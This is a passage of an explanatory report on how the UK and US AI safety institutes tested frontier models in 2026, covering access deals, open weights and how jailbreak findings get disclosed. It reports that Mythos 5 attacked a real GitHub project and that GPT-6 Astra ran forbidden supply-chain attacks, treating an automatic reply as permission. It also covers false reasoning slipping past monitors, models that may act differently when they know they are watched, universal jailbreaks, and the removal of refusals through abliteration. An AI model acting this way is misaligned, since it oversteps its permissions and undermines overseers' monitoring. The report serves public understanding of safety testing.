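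Anthropic published its own analysis on the same day. It had said on September 9, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), that it would examine the transcripts from AISI's test. That post covered four other cases in which Claude models had got into real systems during tests. According to Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, Anthropic replayed the AISI run from one point and found that Mythos 5 started the attack on GitHub 83% of the time, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models.

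Anthropic and AISI disagree slightly about how easily someone would have caught the behaviour. Anthropic said its internal systems would have flagged it immediately, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. AISI pointed to Anthropic's analysis of one of its own earlier incidents, which concluded that one of the company's monitors would probably have missed it because the model's false reasoning made its actions look acceptable. These were separate incidents, so both statements could be correct, but the earlier one leaves some doubt about Anthropic's assurance.

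AISI and Anthropic wrote separate reports, though Kumari called the publications a joint review. All six people who wrote AISI's report were from the institute. The two organisations shared findings and agreed on terms under which a few people at each could read the full transcripts. AISI was also giving METR, an independent testing organisation, access for a separate review. AISI's report was harsher than the one before it, although working this closely with a developer could easily have led to a softer one.

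### GPT-6 Astra

AISI used what it had learned from the July incident to test GPT-6 Astra before its release. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains that other AI models simulated the whole environment, so nothing the agents did could reach a real person. AISI switched off OpenAI's filters to see what the model would attempt without them. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-6 Astra completed an unsanctioned supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none.

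AISI then rewrote the instructions to make clear that only certain local systems could be attacked. Astra still occasionally attacked others. It often asked for permission first, which the older models never did, and got an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. Sometimes it took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. The requests for permission are mildly favourable to OpenAI, though less so given how Astra treated the replies.

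AISI considered the main limitation to be that Astra may have recognised the simulation. This could distort the result in either direction, since a model might attack because it recognises that nobody can get hurt, or behave well because it recognises that someone is watching. Järviniemi and colleagues left Astra out of their main experiments a month later because of this problem. The 29.2% is therefore more useful for comparing Astra with earlier OpenAI models in the same test than for predicting what it does in ordinary use, where OpenAI's filters should also block such attacks.

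AISI published its results on Astra 25 days after OpenAI released the model on September 3, but the finding was already public. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a post by Gooding on the blog of the security company Socket, had described AISI's test by September 8. Gooding's source was probably the material that OpenAI published with the model. If so, OpenAI told the public about an institute's results at launch, including a bad one, which it hadn't done with o1.

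At release, OpenAI said its alignment tests showed that Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions. AISI found Astra more than four times as likely to complete a forbidden supply-chain attack. Both can be true, because a model can improve on average while getting worse in a specific and serious way. OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on September 9 to say more about the limits of its tests, including that failing to observe a problem doesn't prove a model reliable in other settings. AISI's report is the better guide to supply-chain attacks, because a customer who had read only OpenAI's general claim would have had the wrong idea about them.

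AISI's next report on Astra, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (December 1, 2026), returned to capabilities. It describes a new mock network called Zero Energy, which has modern defences and no deliberately planted weaknesses. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the network in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that weren't cut short, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The median successful run cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

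AISI had given the models a better starting position than it intended, and no security team was defending the network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported that an official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind, the only home developer, appears in just one title on UK AISI's list up to late October 2026. That title, from December 11, 2025, is about a memorandum of understanding on research that expanded the two organizations' existing collaboration. It does not report an evaluation, and AISI has published no result for a Gemini model under that heading.

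Google's models are also mostly absent from the posts themselves. AISI compared GPT-5.5 with one other OpenAI model and two of Anthropic's. The closed models mentioned in the text of its open-weight report all come from Anthropic or OpenAI, as do the seven models in the main experiments of the October follow-up. AISI didn't name the five models in the August incident, so readers of the post can't tell whether they included a Gemini model. The exception is the December 2026 report on monitoring AI agents, in which AISI named a Google model among several others.

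The list also has no title or summary about a test of a named frontier model from Microsoft, Meta or xAI, even though Microsoft signed its own agreement with AISI in May 2026. None of these companies has a British base that would explain special treatment, so Google's absence doesn't by itself show that AISI protects the home developer. Until late 2026, nearly all of AISI's reports on named closed models were about Anthropic and OpenAI, and Google was one of several companies they didn't cover.

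AISI may have chosen the models that set records for hacking, which in April were Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. That would explain the capability findings but not the October experiments, which included older models such as Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Access is a better explanation for the experiments. The researchers read the full reasoning of every model they studied and needed its hacking filters switched off, so they could use only models whose developers allowed both. Google may not have allowed this on the same terms. Gemini agents probably do misbehave sometimes, since The Indian Express lists Google among the companies that had recently disclosed undesired behaviour by their agents.

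In 2025 a group of British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking a public commitment on AI safety when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without full information about its safety tests. They addressed the complaint to Google, but AISI could have answered part of it by saying whether it had tested the model, when, and what it had found. No entry on its publication list does so. Compared with what AISI has published about Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra, this is a large gap in its coverage of the only frontier developer based in the UK.

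## Why can some models be tested without the developer's consent?

An institute can test an open-weight model without the developer's consent because anyone can download the weights. To use a closed model, it needs an account with the developer or a licensed host, and it needs the developer's help to access the model before release or with its filters switched off. The leading Chinese models are mostly open-weight and the leading American ones mostly closed, so CAISI can usually test Chinese models freely but not American ones. American exceptions include Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and OpenAI's gpt-oss, which are open-weight.

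### Testing a downloaded model

According to an appendix to the assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI downloaded the model's weights from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and ran them on its own cloud servers with the settings Z.ai recommended. It repeated two tests for which Z.ai had published scores, to check that it had set up the model properly.

The check was necessary because whoever runs a model is responsible for running it well. For instance, CAISI had to choose between the full version of GLM-5.2, which stores each of the model's numbers in 16 bits, and a compressed version that uses 8. Compression makes a model cheaper to run but can make it less accurate. CAISI chose the compressed version because Z.ai seemed to be serving it to its customers. With a closed model, the developer or host makes these choices and has a strong incentive to make them well.

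Z.ai took no part in the test. It couldn't see the questions, change the model halfway through or close CAISI's account, and CAISI had no confidentiality terms to follow. Other researchers can download the same weights and repeat any test whose questions are public.

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also remove its safeguards. A closed model's filters run on computers that its users can't reach, but a downloaded model comes without filters and is protected only by the refusals that its developer trained into it. Users can undo that training by training the model further on examples in which it answers requests it would otherwise refuse. Another method, called abliteration, finds the pattern of internal activity that accompanies a refusal and alters the weights to suppress that pattern.

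CAISI tried neither method on GLM-5.2, and it cautioned that its results show only how easily someone could misuse the model through prompts. The model's good scores against public jailbreaks are therefore useful to a company that wants to use GLM-5.2 for customer service, where strangers can only send it messages, but they are weak evidence of what a criminal could do with a private copy.

### What only the developer can provide

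An institute can test a closed model that is already on sale by paying to use its API, which lets software send questions to the model and receive its answers. CAISI used APIs for the American models in the GLM-5.2 report. But its capability tests used versions of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 that have no system-level safeguards and aren't available to the public. Testers want these versions because a filter that blocks a hacking task makes the model look less skilled than it is.

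Agreements with developers can give testers much more access. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that in September 2025 Anthropic described giving government researchers its systems at several stages of development, along with non-public configurations and internal security information. The researchers also had early safeguards and data from its classifiers, the software that detects harmful requests, while they looked for ways around them. Anthropic concluded that deeper access could help government testers find more sophisticated weaknesses, CyberScoop reported.

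The developer decides who gets this help. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) found that companies controlled outside researchers' access and could favour research that suited their own priorities or threatened their business less. A government institute has more standing than a university team but still needs the developer's consent. The scheme President Trump ordered in June 2026 for examining models before release is also voluntary, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

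### How the set-up affects the comparison

CAISI ran the models in the GLM-5.2 report as follows.

| | American closed models | Chinese open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Where they ran | Cloud-based API services | CAISI's own cloud servers |
| Capability tests | Filters off, trained refusals intact | No filters, trained refusals intact |
| Hijacking and safeguards tests | Filters on, as the public gets them | No filters, as in a downloaded copy |

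No model had filters in the capability tests, so they compare the models fairly and are a good guide to what each can do at its best. But a criminal can't buy GPT-5.5 without its filters, whereas anyone can get GLM-5.2 in the form CAISI tested. For someone worried about crime, the American lead in hacking is therefore smaller than the gap in scores, and how much smaller depends on how well the American filters work.

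In the safeguards tests, the American models had filters and the Chinese ones had none. CAISI wanted to test each model as people would get it, which is a fair way to compare the risks of a closed product and a downloaded one. It is a less fair way to compare how careful OpenAI and Z.ai were, because some of the difference comes from Z.ai's decision to release the weights. Z.ai's own paid service may have filters, but CAISI didn't test it and warned that tests of such services could give different results, especially on security and safeguards.

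To separate these effects, testers could also compare GLM-5.2 with an American open-weight model such as gpt-oss, both without filters, and compare Z.ai's paid service with OpenAI's.

The capability tests include Mythos Preview, but the safeguards tests do not. Anthropic let only selected partners use the model, so there may have been no public version for CAISI to copy.

### What is public about the agreements

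NIST announced the first two American agreements in August 2024 (*U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*). OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum of understanding that gave the U.S. AI Safety Institute access to their models before and after release. The memoranda were not legally binding, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024).

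By May 2026 the government had renegotiated both agreements. A spokesperson told Axios that the partnerships "reflect updated MOUs" (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). The new terms follow Lutnick's directives and the AI Action Plan, according to NIST's press release *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, which also announced the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Experts from other agencies may take part in the tests, and they give CAISI regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. NIST didn't mention whether CAISI may publish its results, whether developers can review drafts, or how either side can end an agreement.

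The British government has published the full text of three memoranda that its science department, DSIT, signed in 2025. Under DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), the two sides continue an existing research collaboration through AISI. Under the more tentative *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (DSIT, 2025), the partnership "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information. Neither memorandum guarantees AISI access to unreleased models.

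Google DeepMind made the firmest commitment, agreeing in DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) to give AISI "priority technical access to its frontier models". The memorandum lasts 36 months and names Google LLC of Mountain View, California, as the company, although Google DeepMind is based in London. It also covers a possible "Gemini for Government" offer for British departments and a version of Gemini based on England's national curriculum. Google is to get no advantage under it in competing for government contracts, but AISI would still be testing a product that the rest of the government was considering.

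None of the three memoranda is legally binding, and none has a clause on publishing test results, reviewing drafts or ending the arrangement early. Other documents probably govern the tests, since all three memoranda leave binding agreements unaffected, and Anthropic's and OpenAI's refer to partnerships with AISI that already existed. Any confidentiality terms are more likely to be in separate contracts.

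Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister at DSIT, answered a January 2026 parliamentary question about whether AISI had received the same early access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta as it had to Google's Gemini 3. He said the government gave no "running commentary" on the models it tested or had access to, because of "commercial and security sensitivities", and that AISI aimed to publish results where it could. The answer is on the website Parallel Parliament.

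Nine months later Narayan himself announced that AISI was evaluating "the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. The government can evidently make an exception and name a model when it wants to show that AISI still has access. If the question was right about Gemini 3, a lack of early access also can't explain why AISI's publication list has no result for that model.

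### What confidentiality terms might look like

Some of CAISI's partnerships may be cooperative research and development agreements, a type of contract between federal laboratories and outside organisations. Its partnership with the data company Scale AI seems to be one, judging by FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The law on these agreements, section 3710a of title 15 of the US Code, forbids a laboratory from disclosing trade secrets or confidential business information it gets from its partner. It also lets the laboratory withhold results of the joint work for up to five years if they would have been confidential had the partner supplied them.

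This law may not apply to the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, which are publicly described only as memoranda of understanding. If it did, CAISI would have to keep confidential how the companies' filters work. Its own measurement of how often a jailbreak got past those filters would more likely count as a result of the joint work, which the law would allow CAISI to withhold but not require it to.

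Developers' contracts with private evaluators are better-documented evidence of what developers want. Reuters saw one that can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight*. Two people familiar with the talks said that, as recently as October 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what outside evaluators could publish. Anthropic disputed that this described all its discussions. OpenAI said it didn't seek approval over whole reports but did remove confidential information.

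NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes the three levels of access that Anthropic then set out. Evaluators at the lowest level, including the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need approval to publish. Those at the two higher levels don't, but Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluators can publicly challenge. METR is at the highest level, and six of its staff have much the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk teams.

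A company can also influence a report without blocking its publication. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*, when OpenAI prepared the final report on its agents' attack on Hugging Face, it changed the structure, tone and emphasis and removed non-public information, though the researchers said the main conclusions did not change.

AISI and CAISI may have better terms than these private evaluators, because a company can replace a consultancy more easily than it can replace a government. AISI's reports on Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra show that it can publish at least some adverse findings. Its contracts may give it that right, or the companies may have agreed to those particular reports.

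### How quickly access can end

In 2026 the British institute learned that a voluntary agreement does little to protect its access to models. On June 12 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic suspended the models for every customer to avoid difficulties in complying, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. The Commerce Department lifted the order less than three weeks later, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Until then, even a British tester who was paying for Fable 5 would have lost access.

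In September, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without letting AISI test it beforehand. This was the first time the company had left AISI out of its pre-release tests, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. AISI had published its report on Mythos 5's actions against real people four weeks earlier, and the timing raises the question of whether Anthropic was retaliating.

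The American government's wishes are a better explanation. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), the government had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until American officials had tested them. A senior official said this was "because they're American companies" and described it as existing policy for every new frontier model. Anthropic had also told AISI that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. But AISI had tested Mythos 5 when it was also restricted to selected American organisations, and Ticong asked why Mythos 5.1 was different. Neither Anthropic nor the White House has publicly answered.

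AISI still tested GPT-6 Astra before its release on September 3. That fits the official's account if American officials had finished with the model first.

On October 12, following talks with Washington, the British government announced that AISI would keep its early access after all. Narayan was "very confident" about testing the latest models but wouldn't promise that the arrangement would last. He said a country that depends on other people's technology has to be "clear-eyed" about how long any such deal will hold (quoted in Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

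The American restrictions in June had already worried other countries' institutes. Delegates at a meeting in Seoul asked for earlier access to relevant American government information before Washington took similar action again, according to Yoo (2026), in *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says*.

### Could an institute simply pay for access?

Either institute could test many released American models as an ordinary customer and publish the results without asking the developer. For the safeguards tests in its GLM-5.2 report, CAISI used the versions of Opus 4.8, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 that are sold to the public.

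There is plenty of precedent for testing models without the developer's consent. Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis regularly publish scores for named models. Scale evaluated about 30 frontier models on DualChem, a set of 600 questions it developed with CAISI about chemistry that could be used for good or bad purposes. It found that models usually answered even when they recognised a possible bad use. AISI's first test, of the five models named after colours, also covered publicly available products.

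The tests would be affordable even for CAISI, which has $10 million a year. AISI put the cost of a hacking task at about $15 for Opus 4.6. At that rate, one attempt at each of the 285 puzzles in CAISI's CTF-Archive would cost about $4,300. Ten successful runs by GPT-6 Astra on AISI's hardest mock network would cost about the same. Staff time would add a good deal to these costs. CAISI also has to pay for servers when it tests Chinese models.

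The developers' terms of service are a greater obstacle, because they generally forbid customers to get around a product's safeguards, which is what a jailbreak test tries to do. A developer that noticed could close the account, and a government body may not want to break a supplier's terms. The institute could ask for an exemption, but then it would need the developer's consent. Ordinary capability tests don't have this problem, so an institute could publish their results with less risk.

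Paid access also limits what testers can do. Filters would block some hacking and biology tasks, so the institute would measure how well the product is protected instead of how dangerous the underlying model is. The questions in a private test would pass through the developer's or host's computers, which might be unacceptable for sensitive material. Ordinary customers can't buy access to some of the most capable models, including Mythos 5.1.

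These limits matter much less to a company choosing a product, because it will use the released model through the same service, with the filters on, and wants to know how often that product fails. The findings that customers need most are therefore among those that depend least on special access. An institute's main reason to hold back would be fear that the developer might withhold its next unreleased model.

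A closed Chinese model would put CAISI in much the same position. The nearest case so far is Kimi K3 before its weights were public. UK AISI and CAISI could run only a few tests on it, so they based their estimate of its overall hacking ability on a single benchmark, which made the margin of error wider than for the other models. If Chinese developers stopped releasing weights, CAISI would have to buy access from companies that its own government calls adversaries and send its test questions to their servers. It would be unlikely to get a version without filters or any help from the developer's staff.

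## Should findings be published or passed privately to the developer?

An institute that finds a weakness in a model can tell the developer, the public or both, depending on what the testing is for. If the aim is to get weaknesses repaired before anyone uses them to do harm, the developer has to know about them. Findings have to be published if the testing is meant to let the public, buyers and legislators judge how well developers protect their products.

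The institutes' own statements emphasise helping developers fix their models. When CAISI signed its first agreements in August 2024, it planned to give Anthropic and OpenAI feedback on how to make their models safer. According to AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, the institute tests safeguards to help governments understand AI's risks and to help developers strengthen their systems. These aims do not include informing the public, although AISI wrote in its Trends Report that the public needed to understand how fast AI was developing.

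### How coordinated disclosure works

Computer security faced this choice long before AI did. If a researcher finds a flaw in a program and publishes it at once, criminals learn about it before anyone can repair it. If the researcher tells only the company that makes the program, the company may do nothing. Coordinated disclosure is the usual compromise:

1. The researcher reports the flaw privately to the company.
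2. They agree on an embargo, a limited period in which the researcher keeps quiet.
3. The company repairs the flaw and sends the repair to its customers.
4. When the embargo ends, the researcher or the company publishes an account of the flaw.

The embargo traditionally lasted a few months, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave's *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (2026). The deadline gives a company a reason to hurry, because the flaw will become public whether or not the repair is ready. Once it is public, customers can find out whether they need to update, and other companies can see what to look for in their own products. If a flaw affects several companies, a coordinator can tell them all. The best-known coordinator, CERT/CC, is part of the Software Engineering Institute in the United States and has done this since 1988.

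*From bugs to bypasses*, a joint post by AISI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in September 2025, suggested how to adapt this practice to AI safeguards. It started from the NCSC's existing toolkit for software flaws, according to the trade publication Professional Security. Developers would run programmes through which outsiders could report ways around a safeguard, sometimes for a reward. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, the post advises developers to define what counts as a success, look for weaknesses themselves before inviting others to, and make reports easy to track and reproduce. The two bodies warned that sorting through the reports could take a lot of work and that having a programme doesn't by itself make a model safer.

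The advice leaves open the last step of coordinated disclosure, which is publication. It lists "How public and open should such programs be?" as a question for further research, along with how to judge the severity of a weakness without knowing how people will use the model, and how to handle attacks that work on several companies' models. The advice is also for developers who want reports from outsiders, so it doesn't settle what AISI should do with its own findings.

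If a weakness is reported privately, with no deadline or publication to follow, the developer decides how serious it is, whether and when to fix it, and whether customers ever hear about it. Barton-Cooper, who manages research at the training programme MATS, and Gleave, who runs the testing nonprofit FAR.AI, say this is normal for private researchers. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for reports of jailbreaks related to biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, but only under confidentiality agreements, and Anthropic's covers even weaknesses it has already fixed. Gleave found that companies listened to FAR.AI but disputed how serious its findings were, set their own timetables and didn't promise to act. Both men would benefit from better terms for testers, but they quote the companies' rules directly.

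Some developers may have no channel for reporting jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. The gap extends beyond the frontier developers. In *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined 264 companies and found that 36% had no channel for reporting security flaws and only 18% explicitly mentioned AI-specific risks.

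### What the institutes found in 2025

The institutes' best-documented private work is from the summer of 2025. In July CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025). In some circumstances, a skilled attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites where they were logged in. CAISI at first thought that OpenAI's protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, but it then combined the flaws with an agent hijacking attack, which worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

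AISI worked with OpenAI for longer. From May 2025 it tested the safeguards meant to stop ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping anyone misuse biology. The two teams met about once a week, and AISI sent more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. OpenAI responded to some by changing its software and to others by changing how it enforced its rules or retraining its classifiers. OpenAI also reported AISI's view that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. By the end, building a universal jailbreak required sophisticated techniques and set off many alarms, so OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before they finished.

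Anthropic gave both institutes several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, the filters that protect its models against jailbreaks. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the institutes found weaknesses both before and after the filters went into use. Anthropic patched some of them, but one universal jailbreak led it to redesign the system because a patch would not have stopped similar attacks. It said only that it was using another recent universal jailbreak to improve its safeguards, so that one may not have been fixed yet. Anthropic did not give the total number of weaknesses, any dates, or a measure of how much harder its filters had become to beat.

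OpenAI and Anthropic both published their accounts on September 12, 2025. AISI published a short post that referred readers to them. Thirteen days later, NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) also referred readers to the companies' accounts and presented the work as protecting American AI. Almost everything the public learned about the two governments' findings therefore came from the companies whose products had the weaknesses.

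### GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6

A more serious finding came out faster in 2026. On April 23, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reported that AISI had found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied, including when the model was working as an agent. The jailbreak took AISI's experts six hours to develop. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but AISI couldn't check the final set-up because the version OpenAI gave it had a configuration problem.

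AISI included the finding in its own post a week later. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, which is based on that post, gives the same account of the jailbreak, the six hours and the missing check. OpenAI also had no reason to admit the check was missing if it wasn't. So we know OpenAI tried to fix the weakness, but not whether it succeeded.

The next model had similar problems. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, AISI tested the safeguards in several rounds and found universal jailbreaks for hacking in each, often within hours. Jailbreaking did not seem to reduce the model's hacking ability. OpenAI wrote that it had "worked to reproduce and mitigate" the jailbreaks AISI reported, and added that AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

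OpenAI was more definite about its private testers. For both models, it wrote that it had blocked or mitigated all the serious weaknesses they had found and it had verified by launch. It made no such claim about AISI's jailbreaks of GPT-5.5, and "worked to" is weaker than "mitigated". Anyone reading the two cards quickly could miss the difference.

The table compares these cases with the steps of coordinated disclosure.

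| Case | Private notice | Public deadline | Repair | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent, CAISI, 2025 | Yes | None announced | Within one business day | By OpenAI, about two months later |
| Anthropic's filters, both institutes, 2025 | Yes | None announced | Several made, at least one apparently unfinished | By Anthropic, without dates or totals |
| GPT-5.5, AISI, 2026 | Yes | None announced | Several updates, final version unchecked | By OpenAI at launch, then by AISI |
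| GPT-5.6, AISI, 2026 | Yes | None announced | Attempted for the reported jailbreaks | By OpenAI at launch |

The ChatGPT Agent case followed the usual order of notice, repair and publication. But no announced deadline required OpenAI to publish the flaws, and it wrote the published account itself. It didn't say whether anyone had exploited the flaws before the repair, which customers would want to know.

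### The case for telling only the developer

The best reason for secrecy is that anyone who can copy text can use a working universal jailbreak, and a variation may still work after the company has blocked the exact wording. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that flaws in machine-learning systems are often hard to pin down but easy to exploit, because the systems are shaped by data rather than by a programmer's logic. These problems justify keeping a jailbreak method secret for much longer than the details of an ordinary software flaw.

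The risk of helping criminals doesn't justify keeping the weakness itself secret. The 2024 report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the results of a jailbreak and left out the method. OpenAI and AISI did much the same with GPT-5.5. Criminals who read that a jailbreak took six hours do learn that an attempt is worth making, but they could have guessed that, because AISI had already said publicly that it had broken every system it tested.

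Developers also have a good case for keeping faults in unreleased products private. Much of AISI's work with OpenAI in 2025 was on prototypes, and a weakness that OpenAI fixed before launch never affected a customer. Publishing every fault in a prototype would punish companies for giving testers early access. This argument no longer applies once a product is released, so it does not cover the weaknesses that the institutes found in Anthropic's filters after deployment.

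The third argument is that private work leads to faster and better repairs. OpenAI, for instance, let AISI read the reasoning of its monitoring software and switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. Real attackers have no such help, so the institutes can find weaknesses that would take a criminal much longer to find. For the same reason, readers of a published figure such as "within hours" could overestimate the danger unless the institute explains what help it had.

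But a flaw can be fixed quickly and still be made public afterwards. OpenAI fixed ChatGPT Agent in a day and then disclosed the problem publicly. After the GPT-5.5 result was published, OpenAI still gave AISI the same kind of inside access for the GPT-5.6 tests that summer. Anthropic also kept cooperating after 2024, though a developer might react differently to a finding that cost it a large contract. So far the record supports publishing after a repair more than never publishing.

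### What outsiders can't find out

If an institute reports a flaw only to the developer, outsiders can't tell whether the repair worked. In September 2026 OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra was significantly more resistant to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, citing internal and external testing. That may be true, but customers can't verify it. It would help if the testers attacked the repaired version and published how much longer they needed to break it.

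OpenAI's automated search for jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 found one that completed 10% of a set of hacking tasks despite the safeguards. After further work, the same attack completed none. OpenAI published both figures, which shows that a company can give results without revealing the attack. The figures don't show that a new attack would fail, but they're more informative than a statement that OpenAI has strengthened its safeguards.

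Outsiders also cannot tell how often developers refuse to fix a weakness. The only detailed public accounts of private work come from companies that chose to write about it, and companies rarely disclose that they ignored a warning. Gleave's experience suggests that refusals and delays happen. Developers probably listen more to a government institute than to FAR.AI, but neither the British nor the American institute publishes the number of weaknesses it has reported or how many remain.

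The public can't tell from the September 2025 accounts whether either company postponed a launch because of the institutes' findings, or whether the institutes thought either should. It does know that OpenAI released GPT-5.5 before AISI had verified its final safeguards, and released GPT-5.6 while AISI expected more jailbreaks of it. A legislator deciding whether testing should remain voluntary would need to know how often such releases happen.

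Outside pressure also seems to change how companies behave. After the American government acted against Fable 5 in June 2026, reportedly because of a jailbreak related to hacking, Anthropic set up a more open way to report such jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that anyone can use it without a confidentiality agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. Anthropic kept stricter rules for reporting jailbreaks related to biological and chemical weapons. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to pressure rather than to the severity of the risk. That is plausible, but the stricter rules may also reflect the greater danger of publishing jailbreaks that help someone make such a weapon.

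They propose an independent body that would receive reports, set embargoes, and publish how many jailbreaks each model had, how serious they were and how long they took to fix. AISI could publish these figures for its own findings without waiting for such a body. For its 2025 work with OpenAI, a few lines would be enough to give the number of reports, how serious they were, how many OpenAI had dealt with by launch, and how long it took to find a universal jailbreak at the start and end of the work.

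### Chinese developers and open weights

Five days after NIST praised the work with OpenAI and Anthropic, it published the DeepSeek report with Lutnick's warning about foreign AI. Both publications covered agent hijacking. The success rates aren't comparable, because CAISI built its attack on ChatGPT Agent around flaws in that product and used standard simulations for DeepSeek. OpenAI was able to fix its product before the public heard about the problem, but it is unclear whether CAISI told DeepSeek about its weaknesses before publishing, or later gave Moonshot AI or Z.ai the same notice.

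Advance notice would have mattered less for these reports than for ChatGPT Agent. CAISI published success rates, and it used a common jailbreak technique on DeepSeek's models and mostly public attacks on GLM-5.2, so criminals learned little they could use. The new hijacking attacks that CAISI's automated system invented for GLM-5.2 are an exception. Z.ai could use them to train a more resistant model, which would also protect Americans who run it. But sharing them would improve a competitor's product, and CAISI is instructed to help American companies.

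Even with full details, a developer can't repair an open-weight model the way OpenAI repaired ChatGPT Agent. It can fix its own online service immediately and release better weights, but it can't change the copies people have already downloaded.

Once a model's weights are public, private notice to the developer could lead to a useful repair for hijacking but could do little about misuse. The victim of a hijacking is the person running the agent, who has good reason to switch to a safer version or add protections. With a jailbreak, the person running the model wants the harmful answer and will keep the old copy. AISI and CAISI reported on Kimi K3 before its weights came out, so Moonshot AI could still have strengthened the model's refusals or postponed the release of the weights.

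Publishing findings has an extra benefit for open-weight models, because the developer usually doesn't know who is running them and so can't warn those users privately. That is a good reason for CAISI to publish what it finds in open-weight Chinese models, and it applies equally to American ones such as gpt-oss. The developer of a closed model can fix it for every customer at once, which justifies withholding the findings until the fix is made, but not afterwards.

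## Has the US government restricted what its centre may publish?

The US government probably did restrict what CAISI may publish, though the restriction seems to have been partial or short. In June 2026 unnamed sources told the Wall Street Journal that the White House had ordered CAISI to stop publishing assessments of AI models. The White House has neither confirmed nor denied this, and nobody has made a written instruction public. CAISI published two reports on Chinese models the following month. It has published no full report on an American model since the reported order, but it hadn't published one in the previous 18 months either.

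The evidence for each step varies a good deal.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| May | CAISI's announcement of agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI disappears | Missing from the centre's news list; unnamed sources blame the White House |
| June 2 | President Trump orders a classified test of AI models' hacking skills | Text of the order |
| By June 9 | White House officials tell CAISI to stop publishing model assessments | Unnamed sources |
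| July 17 or later | CAISI publishes its report on GLM-5.2 | Dates in the report |
| July 23 | AISI and CAISI publish their report on Kimi K3 | The report |
| By November 8 | CAISI's officials answer informally to a White House office | Two unnamed former officials |

### The reported halt

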